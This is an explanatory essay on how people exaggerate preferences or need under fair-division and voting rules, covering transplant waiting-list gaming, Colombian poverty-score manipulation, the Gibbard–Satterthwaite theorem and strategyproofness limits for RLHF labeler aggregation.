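Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are dividing a desk, a bed, a sofa and a lamp. Dana's true values are 30, 30, 30 and 10 points, in that order. If she reports them honestly, she gets only the lamp when Eli gives all 100 points to the sofa and Fay gives 90 to the sofa and 5 each to the desk and bed. Eli must get the sofa, since he wants nothing else, and Fay needs both the desk and the bed to reach 10 points. That leaves Dana with the lamp, which is also worth 10 points to her.

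Dana can avoid this by claiming the lamp is worthless and splitting her points equally among the other three items. The rule first maximises the number of people who get something they value. If Dana got none of the three items, someone else would have at least two of them, and the rule could give her one without leaving that person with nothing. Her worst possible result therefore rises from 10 points to 30.

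Psomas and Verma use this example to prove that every rule that maximises the lowest utility is obviously manipulable, even with three people and four items. Adding a lottery doesn't help. Maximising the sum of normalised values does better on this test when there are at least three people and the rule breaks ties suitably. Whatever someone reports, the others may outbid them on everything, so no lie improves the worst case. In the best case, an honest person already gets every item except their least favourite.

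The test for obvious manipulability misses some lies. Maximising the sum passes when reports aren't normalised, even though reporting the maximum for every item is then a safe lie. It passes because an honest person's best outcome is already to win everything they want and their worst is to win nothing, so lying can't improve either. Although failing the test is strong evidence against a rule, passing it isn't strong evidence in the rule's favour.

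In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) find a similar lie when people can share each item. They study an egalitarian rule that gives everyone the same fraction of what the whole collection would be worth to them, or comes as close as it can without waste. The values below are from one of their examples, which we can read as dividing the time in four rooms. Only the proportions within each row matter.

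| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eli | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fay | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If all three are honest, Dana gets Room 1 for 93 percent of the time. Eli gets Room 2, Fay gets Room 3, and Eli and Fay split Room 4 and the remaining time in Room 1. Each person ends up with about 56 percent of what all four rooms would be worth to them. If Dana reports only 2.5 for Room 1, she seems to be getting less than the others, so the rule gives her the whole room, and the percentage she truly gets rises to 60.

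Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this works for small misreports in general. A person gains by understating the value of the items they receive in full and overstating the value of the items they don't receive at all, provided the lie doesn't change who shares what. With chores, the directions are reversed, so people gain by exaggerating how unpleasant their own chores are and understating how unpleasant everyone else's are.

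The paper contrasts this with a competitive rule, which gives everyone the same budget of pretend money and sets prices so that people's purchases use up all the goods. Under that rule, people who exaggerate the value of an item they wouldn't otherwise receive change nothing unless the claim is large enough to win them some of it. They can gain by lying about items they do receive, but whether to raise or lower the value depends on everyone's reports. Under the egalitarian rule, people know which way to lie without seeing any other report.

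### Exaggerating with yes-or-no answers

If an assistant asked only yes-or-no questions, people couldn't exaggerate how strongly they feel, but they could still claim to want more changes than they do. Suppose two people share an assistant with six kinds of notification. The available settings are none, the first two, the first three or all six. One person wants none, and the other wants the first three. Each notification that isn't set as a person wants counts as one point of dissatisfaction for that person.

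The worst-off rule turns on the first two, which leaves one person with 2 points of dissatisfaction and the other with 1. If the person who wants three claims to want all six, turning on only two seems to leave them with 4 points. The rule then turns on the first three, which seems to leave both people with 3 points but gives the person who lied exactly what they wanted.

Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, use an example with four possible outcomes to prove that no strategyproof rule can always minimise the greatest dissatisfaction, and that none can always make people's dissatisfaction as equal as possible. Their proof assumes that people judge an outcome by the number of issues on which it differs from their own view. Rules that favour the worst-off can be strategyproof in narrower settings, such as some cases of dividing goods where people say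 only whether they want each item.

### When complaining fails or backfires

Botan and colleagues prove that, in their setting, nobody can gain under a worst-off rule by refusing to answer or by reporting the opposite of their view on every issue. If someone doesn't answer, the rule no longer takes their dissatisfaction into account, so it is less likely to choose something they like. The notification lie worked because it exaggerated a real wish for more notifications. Rules that equalise dissatisfaction don't have this protection, so someone can gain even by reporting the exact opposite of what they want.

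With only two restaurants, A could safely lie by complaining about X, but a third makes this risky, as it did under averaging. Suppose Z is worth 5 to A and 6 to each of the others. X still wins if everyone is honest, but Z's lowest score is 5, which beats Y's 4. If A complains only about X, the group goes to Z, and A gets 5 instead of 6. To get Y, A has to complain about both X and Z. That works if the others are honest, but if B gives Y a 0, all three restaurants tie and A may still end up at Z.

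A user can gain from a small lie but lose from a large one. If Dana claims that Room 1 is worthless to her, the egalitarian rule divides it between Eli and Fay and gives her 46 percent of Rooms 2 and 3. Measured by her true preferences, her fraction of the rooms' total value falls from 56 percent to 18 percent.

When people only rank the options, they can complain by moving the one they are about to get further down their list. Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2026), in *Rawlsian Assignments*, study this problem in Uruguayan housing cooperatives, where families rank the apartments in a new building and each gets one. They propose a rule that first makes it as unlikely as possible that families get their last choice, then that they get one of their two lowest choices, and so on.

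Suppose families 1 and 2 rank three apartments a, b, c, and family 3 ranks them a, c, b. The rule gives family 3 apartment c for certain, because the other families rank it last. If family 3 pretends to rank c last too, all the lists are identical, and each family has a one-in-three chance of each apartment. Family 3 gains a chance of getting a, but may end up with b, its true last choice. If a is worth 10 to family 3 and b is worth 0, lying benefits it on average only if c is worth less than 5.

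Under a rule that minimises the worst rank anyone receives, people can sometimes change their chances of getting a better apartment by swapping two that they like less in their reported ranking. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that no such rule can fully prevent this when at least three people take part. Their own rule does block some other tactics. For example, no group of people can change anyone's chance of getting a low-ranked apartment by reordering only the apartments they rank higher.

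### The case for helping the worst-off anyway

Worst-off rules respond to a real failing of averages. Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower bound on how badly a single reward model fits a minority. If $\phi^*$ is the vector of weights that the model learns and $\phi_u^*$ the vector that describes group $u$, then

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the labelers, $D$ is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector, and $\epsilon$ measures how much further the group's preferences are from some comparison group's than any other group's are. The bound is informative only for a group that stands out in this way. The smaller or more unusual such a group is, the larger the mismatch must be, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix it.

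There is also a moral argument for favouring the worst-off. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their position in society. He expected them to put the worst-off first, but the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall total. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the idea to AI and suggests that people behind the veil might favour egalitarian principles. A strong version of these principles would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel argues that AI now shapes society's basic institutions, so standards of justice apply to it and require particular attention to its effect on the worst-off.

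Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested the prediction in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were actually bots, and an AI assistant. Some positions offered much bigger harvests than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

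In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among participants who didn't know their position as among those who did. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged later moved to a position where this no longer benefited them. Of these, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their position made the same choice again, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it.

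The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. With only 235 participants, that study could have missed a modest effect, but the descriptions used in the earlier studies may also have influenced people's choices. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers cautioned that they had tested only a harvesting scenario and that results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

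The game's bigger limitation, for an assistant that relies on users' reports, is that it fixed everyone's position, so nobody could claim to have fewer trees than they had. Participants chose between principles for an assistant that could see who was disadvantaged, and they might choose differently if it had to ask. In practice, queues that serve the neediest first face the problem of people overstating their need.

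Evidence from the housing cooperatives suggests that the worst-off can benefit greatly if people report honestly. Demeulemeester and Pereyra compared their rule with probabilistic serial, a standard lottery method in which people gradually claim shares of their favourite remaining apartment. The standard method left at least one family with some chance of getting its last choice in 22 of 24 cooperatives, compared with three under their rule. However, fewer families could expect to get their first choice under their rule. The comparison assumes that families ranked the apartments honestly, but they may already have had a reason to misreport, because the cooperatives' current rule also minimises the worst rank.

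Exaggeration can also stop a rule from helping the people it was designed for. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) compares how voting rules that give points for each place in a ranking perform with and without a manipulator. Some of these rules serve the worst-off voter well when everyone is honest, but are very easy to manipulate. When there was a manipulator, the Borda count often served the worst-off voter better than the rules designed to do so, even though it is also easy to manipulate.

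In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak takes a position between Rawls and Harsanyi, arguing that everyone's well-being should count but that of the relatively worse off should count more. One simple rule of this kind takes a weighted average of an option's mean score and its lowest score. In the example with 100 people, the false 0 still makes Y win if the lowest score has a weight of more than about 44 percent. At 25 percent the lie fails, although a point for the person with the lowest score still counts about 34 times as much as a point for anyone else.

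## Do people overstate their need when the neediest are served first?

Transplant waiting lists and anti-poverty programmes are probably the closest real-world equivalents of a rule that puts the worst-off first. They rank people by need and serve the neediest first, so people can move ahead of others by appearing worse off than they are. Researchers have found strong signs of exaggeration in both settings, but doctors and officials acting on other people's behalf seem to be responsible for much of it, and exaggeration can be hard to distinguish from real need.

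### Intensive care as a way up the liver list

In the early 2000s, more than 2,000 Americans a year died waiting for a liver. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all other local patients on the waiting list. Since doctors decide who needs intensive care, a hospital could move a patient up the list by transferring them there.

The transplant network then switched to a score called MELD, which uses three blood tests to predict a patient's risk of death. Being in intensive care no longer raised a patient's priority. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the switch with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker.

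The fall was much larger in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same livers:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, one centre in the area | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Their average MELD score, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Their average MELD score, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

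A centre with no local rival had less reason to exaggerate, because most livers stayed in the area and would go to its own patients anyway. Before the switch, intensive care recipients in areas with competing centres had lower MELD scores, which wouldn't be expected if those areas just had sicker patients. Even so, Snyder doesn't claim that competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways.

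All of this is inferred from patterns in the data. More direct evidence comes from press reports, cited by Snyder, that some University of Illinois patients who were supposedly in intensive care spent weekends at home. One was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. The university paid a $2 million fine.

Snyder found no evidence that the gaming took livers away from the sickest patients. If it had, recipients should have become sicker after the switch, especially where centres competed, but the number of centres made no clear difference. Each centre probably put its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out, and filling expensive beds did very little to change who got a liver.

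### Balloon pumps and the heart list

The US heart list still ranks patients largely by their treatment. As the blog post *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016) puts it, a doctor can "treat your priority" as well as the illness. The transplant network acknowledged in 2016 that its rules seemed to encourage overuse of intensive treatments, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Do hospitals have too much control over who receives heart transplants?*

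In October 2018, the network replaced its three levels of urgency with six. UNOS (2019), the organisation that ran the list, said the aim was to separate out the most urgent patients more accurately. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart from inside the aorta, went into the second-highest level, while those with a long-term implanted pump went into the fourth.

In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite a rapid rise in the use of balloon pumps, from 7.0 to 24.9 percent of patients, and call the practice the "device game". If the doctors exaggerated, they did it by using a treatment that made patients look sicker than they were, not by lying about who had a pump.

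Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, tested whether the new rules had changed doctors' behaviour. They worked out which level each of 1,606 patients who joined the list in the winter before the change would have been in under the new rules. They then compared this group with 1,567 patients who joined in the same months a year later. The share of patients in the second-highest level was 14 percentage points higher than expected. The share with a balloon pump at the time of listing rose by 4 points, and the share with a request for an exception to the rules rose by 12.

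The patients themselves probably didn't change that much in a year. Doctors may have had good medical reasons to use more pumps, but one group of patients makes this less likely to be the full explanation. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looks at people with unusually stiff, thickened or malformed hearts, who don't generally benefit from the treatments that give patients higher priority under the new system. Most were in the fourth level when they joined the list but tended to be in the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps.

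Deaths on the waiting list are an imperfect measure of how ill patients were. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that, among urgent patients who weren't on a heart-lung machine, the share with balloon pumps rose from 12 to 42 percent while deaths fell from 19 to 7 percent. The fall in deaths could mean that many of the newer patients were less ill, but patients also had less time to die, because waiting times fell from 71 to 19 days.

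Even with this gaming, the new list may work better than the old one. Tolmie, Gibbons and colleagues, in *Association of the 2018 U.S. Heart Allocation Policy Change*, studied 23,043 patients and estimated how much longer people lived because of a transplant. Over the first three years, the average gain per heart rose from 217 to 241 days. For patients in the highest level, it rose from 328 to 700 days.

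### Asking for an exception

Doctors can also argue in writing that a patient is as urgent as others in a higher level, even though the patient doesn't meet the criteria. Of all the ways to gain rank on the heart list, this is the most like typing a complaint to an assistant. One aim of the 2018 rules was to make such exceptions rarer. Instead, the share of heart recipients who had one rose from 10 to 32 percent, according to figures cited by Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*

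A patient moves up the heart transplant waiting list as soon as the doctor submits an exception request, and a regional board reviews the request later. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9 percent of the requests, but 3,007 of the patients, about 26 percent, had received a heart before the board received the paperwork.

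Among them were 174 patients whose requests the boards later denied. Ahn and colleagues had full matching records for 163 of those hearts and estimated that 11,374 other candidates could have received offers for them first. Within six weeks, 1.4 percent of those candidates had died or become too ill for a transplant.

A denial doesn't prove that the doctor exaggerated, since doctors can honestly disagree about urgency. Coemans and colleagues looked instead at how often patients died while waiting, using records for 17,116 people. In the top two levels, patients with exceptions died at about three-quarters the rate of patients who met the standard criteria. However, patients with exceptions in the second level still died at about three times the rate of standard patients in the third. In the third and fourth levels, patients with exceptions died at higher rates than standard patients.

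The paper concludes that the high-priority exceptions are in roughly the right place and that the standard criteria miss many urgent patients. That seems a fair reading of the averages, although they could hide many exaggerated requests. Treating every exception as gaming would hurt the patients whose urgency the criteria miss.

### When doctors falsify the measurements

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than a choice of treatment, but someone still has to report the results. Countries in Eurotransplant, a European organ-allocation organisation, also moved to MELD. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* cites a fall in deaths on the area's liver waiting list from 20 percent in 2002–2005 to 10 percent in 2007.

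In 2012, investigators found that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, had sent Eurotransplant false information about liver patients, in some cases reporting dialysis that had never taken place. Dialysis raises a patient's MELD score because it indicates kidney failure. Audits then found serious irregularities at other German centres, including Leipzig and Munich. A court acquitted the main Göttingen surgeon in 2015, partly because Germany had not made this kind of false reporting a specific crime until 2013.

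In the German case, unlike most of the American evidence, investigators could compare what doctors reported with patients' files. A healthy-looking patient might be in intensive care for a good reason, but investigators could check whether a reported dialysis session had taken place. Exaggeration was therefore still possible after the move to laboratory measures, but it was easier to prove.

### A poverty score with a known cutoff

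Colombia provides the clearest evidence of what can happen when the people running a system learn its formula. In the 1990s, the government began giving families a poverty score from 0 to 100, with 0 the poorest, based on their housing, utilities, education and household make-up. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local officials organised the interviews and processed the answers.

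Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. The national government explained the scoring formula to local officials some time after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

The scores usually matched the recorded answers, so in most places nobody had just overwritten the final score. Camacho and Conover looked for people whose families had almost the same answers as others in the same town and month, and found about 415,000 suspicious cases. Of these, 97 percent had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey from 1993. In one town, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them got a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods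 but had the same answers for schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same person had entered their data.

Nobody observed an official changing an answer, but the other explanations fit poorly. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it wouldn't have caused a break in the scores at exactly 47. National surveys from 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on anyone's benefits, show no such break when scored with the same formula. The formula doesn't produce one by itself, and interviewers didn't shift to poorer neighbourhoods in a way that could explain it.

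The pattern also fits a political motive. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before a new election. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. Some may have been poor people whom the formula had missed, so it isn't clear how many took benefits from someone needier.

### What families say about themselves

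Colombian families may have lied too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid belongings or borrowed children before an interview. But interviewers could see the home and ask for identity documents, which made it hard to fake a whole set of answers.

Mexico provides a more direct test, because staff of its Oportunidades programme visited applicants' homes after they had described their possessions. In *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared what applicants reported with what staff found. Many applicants had left out things they owned, but others claimed to have basic amenities, such as a toilet, that they didn't have. Martinelli and Parker attribute these false claims, which made applicants look less needy, to embarrassment.

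An experiment in Indonesia found a smaller response. For *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to add questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards to a census that determined who got aid. Only randomly chosen provinces got the new questions. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference later faded. Television sales didn't change, so people were probably underreporting their televisions rather than buying fewer.

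These studies suggest that people understate what they have when they think doing so will help them, but far from always. Shame can lead people to overstate what they have instead. It might also keep a user from telling colleagues how badly a plan suits them.

### The formula, the cost and the chance of a check

Colombia's experience may be weaker evidence for secrecy than it seems. Camacho and Conover point out that around the time officials got the formula, the public was also learning that an interview alone didn't guarantee benefits, so demand for low scores may have grown anyway. The government kept the formula secret when it began a second census in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating that census.

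Keeping the scoring formula secret hides exactly how much to exaggerate, but people can usually guess in which direction. A family knows without seeing the formula that owning a washing machine won't make it look poorer. Likewise, if options are judged by their least satisfied user, someone who wants to block an option needs to know only that low scores count against it. Secrecy is more useful when an exaggeration has to be the right size, but it also makes it harder for honest people to spot and challenge mistakes.

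The cost of the false signal matters as well. A balloon pump can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so a doctor has a reason not to use one on a patient who doesn't need it. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2024), in *Rationing through Classification*, model this trade-off. Suppose a transplant is worth 10 to a moderately ill patient, and continuing to wait is worth 4 without a pump and 3 with one. If the patient has a 30 percent chance of a heart without the pump, their expected value is

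$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$$

With the pump, the patient needs a 40 percent chance to get the same expected value, since $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5.8$. A boost that leaves the chance below 40 percent isn't worth the harm. If the pump had no side effects, any boost would be worth it.

In the basic version of the model, where each patient chooses their own treatment, the best policy gives treated patients as much priority as possible without tempting less ill patients to choose the same treatment. A centre that decides for many patients has another reason to hold back on treatment, because raising one patient's priority moves some of its other patients down. This fits Snyder's finding that centres without local rivals used intensive care less.

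Drawbacks don't always stop people from overstating their need, because the reward can be very large. Before 2018, patients at the centres that treated most aggressively waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive ones, according to Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*.

Checks work best if they come before the benefit. Heart patients keep their higher rank while a board reviews their exception request, so they can receive a transplant before the board denies it. For livers, a national board reviews exception requests in advance. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the heart study, notes that approval rates fell after this board took over in 2019, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

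### How far the comparison with an assistant goes

An assistant's users face almost none of these obstacles. Typing "I can't stand this restaurant" takes almost no effort and has no side effects, and no blood test or home visit could show it was false. If only the ease of exaggerating and the chance of being checked mattered, we should expect more exaggeration from these users than from patients on a transplant list.

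But the stakes are far lower for users of an AI system. A surgeon who might exaggerate to save a patient's life would have trouble justifying the same behaviour to get a better dinner. Doctors and mayors also had professional or political reasons to act for other people, whereas users usually speak for themselves. Users may also be restrained by having to face the rest of the group afterwards, though this restraint largely disappears in a large anonymous system.

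The methods that uncovered gaming also depend on features that most assistants lack. Snyder could compare treatment with blood tests, and Camacho and Conover knew exactly where a false score would be most useful. Without an independent measure or a sharp cutoff, the same amount of exaggeration could go unnoticed. We therefore can't use these studies to estimate what share of an assistant's users would exaggerate.

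## Can any rule make honest reporting everyone's best choice?

Averaging rules and worst-off rules both reward exaggeration, and no other formula fixes this in general. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule for choosing among three or more options can make honest reporting everyone's best choice only if the same person always gets their way. Designers can avoid this result only by giving up one of its conditions.

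### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose $n$ people choose one option from a list of at least three. Each person $i$ reports a ranking $P_i$ without ties, and a rule $f$ turns the rankings into one winner. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem in this form: if every option can win, then $f$ is strategyproof exactly when there is a person $i$ such that

$$f(P_1, \dots, P_n) = \text{the top option in } P_i$$

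for every possible combination of rankings. That person is called the dictator, although they need not have any other authority or even know about this power.

Each condition matters. The rule must pick a single winner without using chance. There must be at least three options, because majority vote between two is strategyproof, since the only possible lie is to vote for the option one likes less. Every option must win for some set of rankings, which excludes rules that ignore the reports and rules that consider only two of the options. People can have any ranking, so the designer can't assume, for example, that nobody prefers both 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. to noon.

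Replacing rankings with scores or free text doesn't help. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem about any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome without chance. No nontrivial procedure of this kind can guarantee that everyone has an action that is best whatever the others do. When an assistant reads a group chat and picks one of several restaurants, someone's best message will sometimes depend on what the others write.

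Returning a ranked list instead of one winner doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that, in general, no rule for combining rankings into a group ranking can make honest reporting everyone's best choice while also treating everyone alike and respecting unanimous preferences.

### A proof with two people and three options

There are much shorter proofs of the original theorem. This proof starts with Ana and Ben choosing among X, Y and Z, and assumes only that the rule is strategyproof and that each option can win.

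First, a winner stays the winner if nobody moves it down. Suppose X wins, and then one person changes their ranking without moving X below any option they had ranked it above. If Y wins after the change, their old ranking must have put X above Y, since otherwise someone who truly held the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one. By the same reasoning, their new ranking must put Y above X. But then X has fallen below Y, which we ruled out.

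Second, an option wins if everyone ranks it first. If we start from any reports that make X win, then move X to the top of every ranking and rearrange the rest, X still wins. This also means Z can't win if everyone ranks Y above it. If Z did win, everyone could move Y and Z into their top two places, in that order, and Z would still win, but Y has to win when everyone ranks it first. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the same link between strategyproofness and these two properties, but the rest of its proof is very different.

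Now suppose Ana and Ben disagree about X and Y:

| | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | X or Y |
| Case 2 | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | X, if X won in case 1 |

In case 1, Z can't win because Ana and Ben both prefer X to it. Suppose X wins. In case 2, Z still can't win because both prefer Y to it. Y can't win either, because Ben could then have gained in case 1 by reporting his case 2 ranking. So X wins even though Ben ranks it last. Ben can't rank X any lower, so X wins whenever Ana ranks it first. If Y had won in case 1, the same argument would show that Y wins whenever Ben ranks it first.

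The third option lets us extend Ana's power. If we repeat the argument with a disagreement about Y and Z, either Ana gets Y whenever she ranks it first, or Ben gets Z whenever he ranks it first. Ben can't have that power, because X wins when Ana ranks X first and Ben ranks Z first. So Ana controls Y, and swapping the roles of Y and Z shows that she controls Z too, which makes her a dictator. With only two options we can't take this step, and a rule such as "X unless both want Y" lets each of them get X by ranking it first, without any contradiction.

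*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) also proves the two-person case first and then extends it to larger groups. Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben, who always submit identical rankings, so they act as one voter. By the two-person result, either Chloe or the pair dictates the outcome.

If Chloe dictates whenever Ana and Ben submit identical rankings, she must also get her way when they disagree. Otherwise some other option would win, and it would still win if Ana and Ben both switched to the same ranking with that option at the top. But Chloe's favourite has to win when their rankings are identical. If the pair dictates instead, then for any fixed report by Chloe, either Ana or Ben is a dictator. Chloe's report can't affect which one, because she could then gain by choosing the one whose favourite she prefers. The same steps work for a fourth person, and so on.

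### Rules that use chance

A rule can also use people's reports to set the odds of a lottery. It is then strategyproof if no lie can raise anyone's expected utility. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one person's report or allow only two fixed options to win.

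These mixtures include some sensible-looking rules. For example, a system could draw two options and one person at random, then pick whichever option that person prefers. Nobody has a reason to lie about a choice between two options. Each option's chance of winning is proportional to its points in a Borda count, the method that standard RLHF resembles.

In Kube and Puppe's example, a voter truly ranks a first, b second and d last. They get a to win by falsely swapping a's rival, b, with the unpopular d. Under this lottery, the same lie leaves a's chance of winning at 6/18, lowers b's from 7/18 to 5/18 and raises d's from 0 to 2/18, so the voter is worse off than if they had reported honestly.

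But the lottery can pick an option that everyone ranks below another. If we forbid that, Gibbard's theorem leaves only random dictatorship, which draws one person according to fixed probabilities and picks their favourite option.

Random dictatorship can still miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose Ana values 8 a.m. at 10, noon at 9 and 5 p.m. at 0, while Ben values 8 a.m. at 0, noon at 9 and 5 p.m. at 10. If a coin toss decides whose favourite wins, each gets 5 points on average, but noon would give them both 9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule can always avoid this problem only if it has a single fixed dictator.

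Having people report how strongly they feel would not let the rule find such compromises and stay strategyproof. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* lists, among the extensions to rules that use chance, a theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland about rules that take utilities instead of rankings. With at least three options and no limits on people's preferences, the only strategyproof rules that always choose a unanimous favourite are still random dictatorships.

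To see part of the reason, suppose the system picks Ana at random and offers her either noon for certain or a coin toss between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Her choice honestly reveals something about how strongly she feels. But the rule has to pick 8 a.m. when it is everyone's favourite, so Ana's menu must also include 8 a.m. If it is her favourite, she will take it, and her feelings about noon no longer matter.

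### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof training method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, defined as the labelers' average utility. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the labelers' incentives and not from errors in estimating their preferences.

The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem. Each candidate becomes one possible answer to a single prompt, and each voter becomes a labeler. A labeler's utility is 1 for their first choice and $1-\delta$ for their second, where $\delta$ is tiny. From the third choice down, the utility of their $j$-th choice among $m$ answers is $\delta(m-j)$, which is close to 0. The utilities follow the voter's ranking, so a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule.

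Suppose this method uses no chance. If all labelers agree, it must choose their first or second choice, since anything lower would leave almost no welfare. With at least four answers, this means that at least three of them can win. (If only two could, labelers who all ranked the other two on top would get neither.) By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method therefore has a dictator, say labeler 1. Now take two answers that can win, X and Y, and suppose the labelers have these utilities:

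| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| Each of the other $k-1$ labelers | 0 | 1 |
| Average | $1/k$ | $1-\delta/k$ |

The method picks X because labeler 1 barely prefers it. With ten labelers, average welfare is 0.1 when it could have been almost 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to methods that use chance, using cases where the labelers all have different first choices but the same second choice. They assume such a method must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules with two possible winners. But Gibbard's theorem also permits other rules that depend on one person, such as tossing a coin between a random labeler's first and second choices. That rule would pick the shared second choice half the time, so this part of the proof has a gap.

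The $1/k$ limit still holds because of exaggeration. Suppose each labeler likes one answer of their own and gets nothing from any other. Multiplying a labeler's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change which lottery they would choose, so a strategyproof method can't give their answer a better chance for it. If it did, labelers who cared only a little would claim to care 1,000 times as much. When everyone cares only a little, at least one labeler's answer has a chance of $1/k$ or less. That chance stays the same if the labeler cares enormously instead, and expected welfare is then little more than $1/k$ of the best possible.

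### Letting a random person decide

Random dictatorship achieves this limit when utilities can't be negative. The system draws each of the $k$ people with probability $1/k$ and picks that person's favourite. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s favourite and $x^*$ the option with the highest total utility. The expected total is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \sum_j u_j(x_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i(x^*)$$

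The first step counts only the drawn person's utility, which can't raise the total if nobody's utility is negative. The second step holds because nobody likes $x^*$ more than their own favourite. The last expression is $1/k$ of the best possible total, so no strategyproof method can offer a better guarantee.

The guarantee disappears if options can harm people. Suppose nine people get 1 from X and −1 from Y, while a tenth gets −10 from X and 10 from Y. The totals are −1 for X and 1 for Y. A random dictator picks X nine times out of ten, for an expected total of −0.8. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that the loss has no limit when most people have a weak preference and a few have a strong opposite one. Those few are often the people a designer most wants to protect.

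The paper also tests random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because this damaging pattern didn't occur. However, it still left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did the method that maximised total welfare.

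Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can vary its answers to match the lottery's average effect on each person as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to draw a new dictator for every conversation.

Standard RLHF can come close to doing this by itself. Suppose the training questions match those the model will face, and the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its scores imply. On average, this has the same effect as copying a random labeler's choice each time, which is strategyproof if honest labelers always pick the answer they prefer. The Borda lie works on a model that instead always gives its highest-scoring answer. Even when the model chooses by probability, labelers whose honest choices vary can gain by feigning a stronger preference and picking the same kind of answer every time.

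### Assistants that learn by watching people

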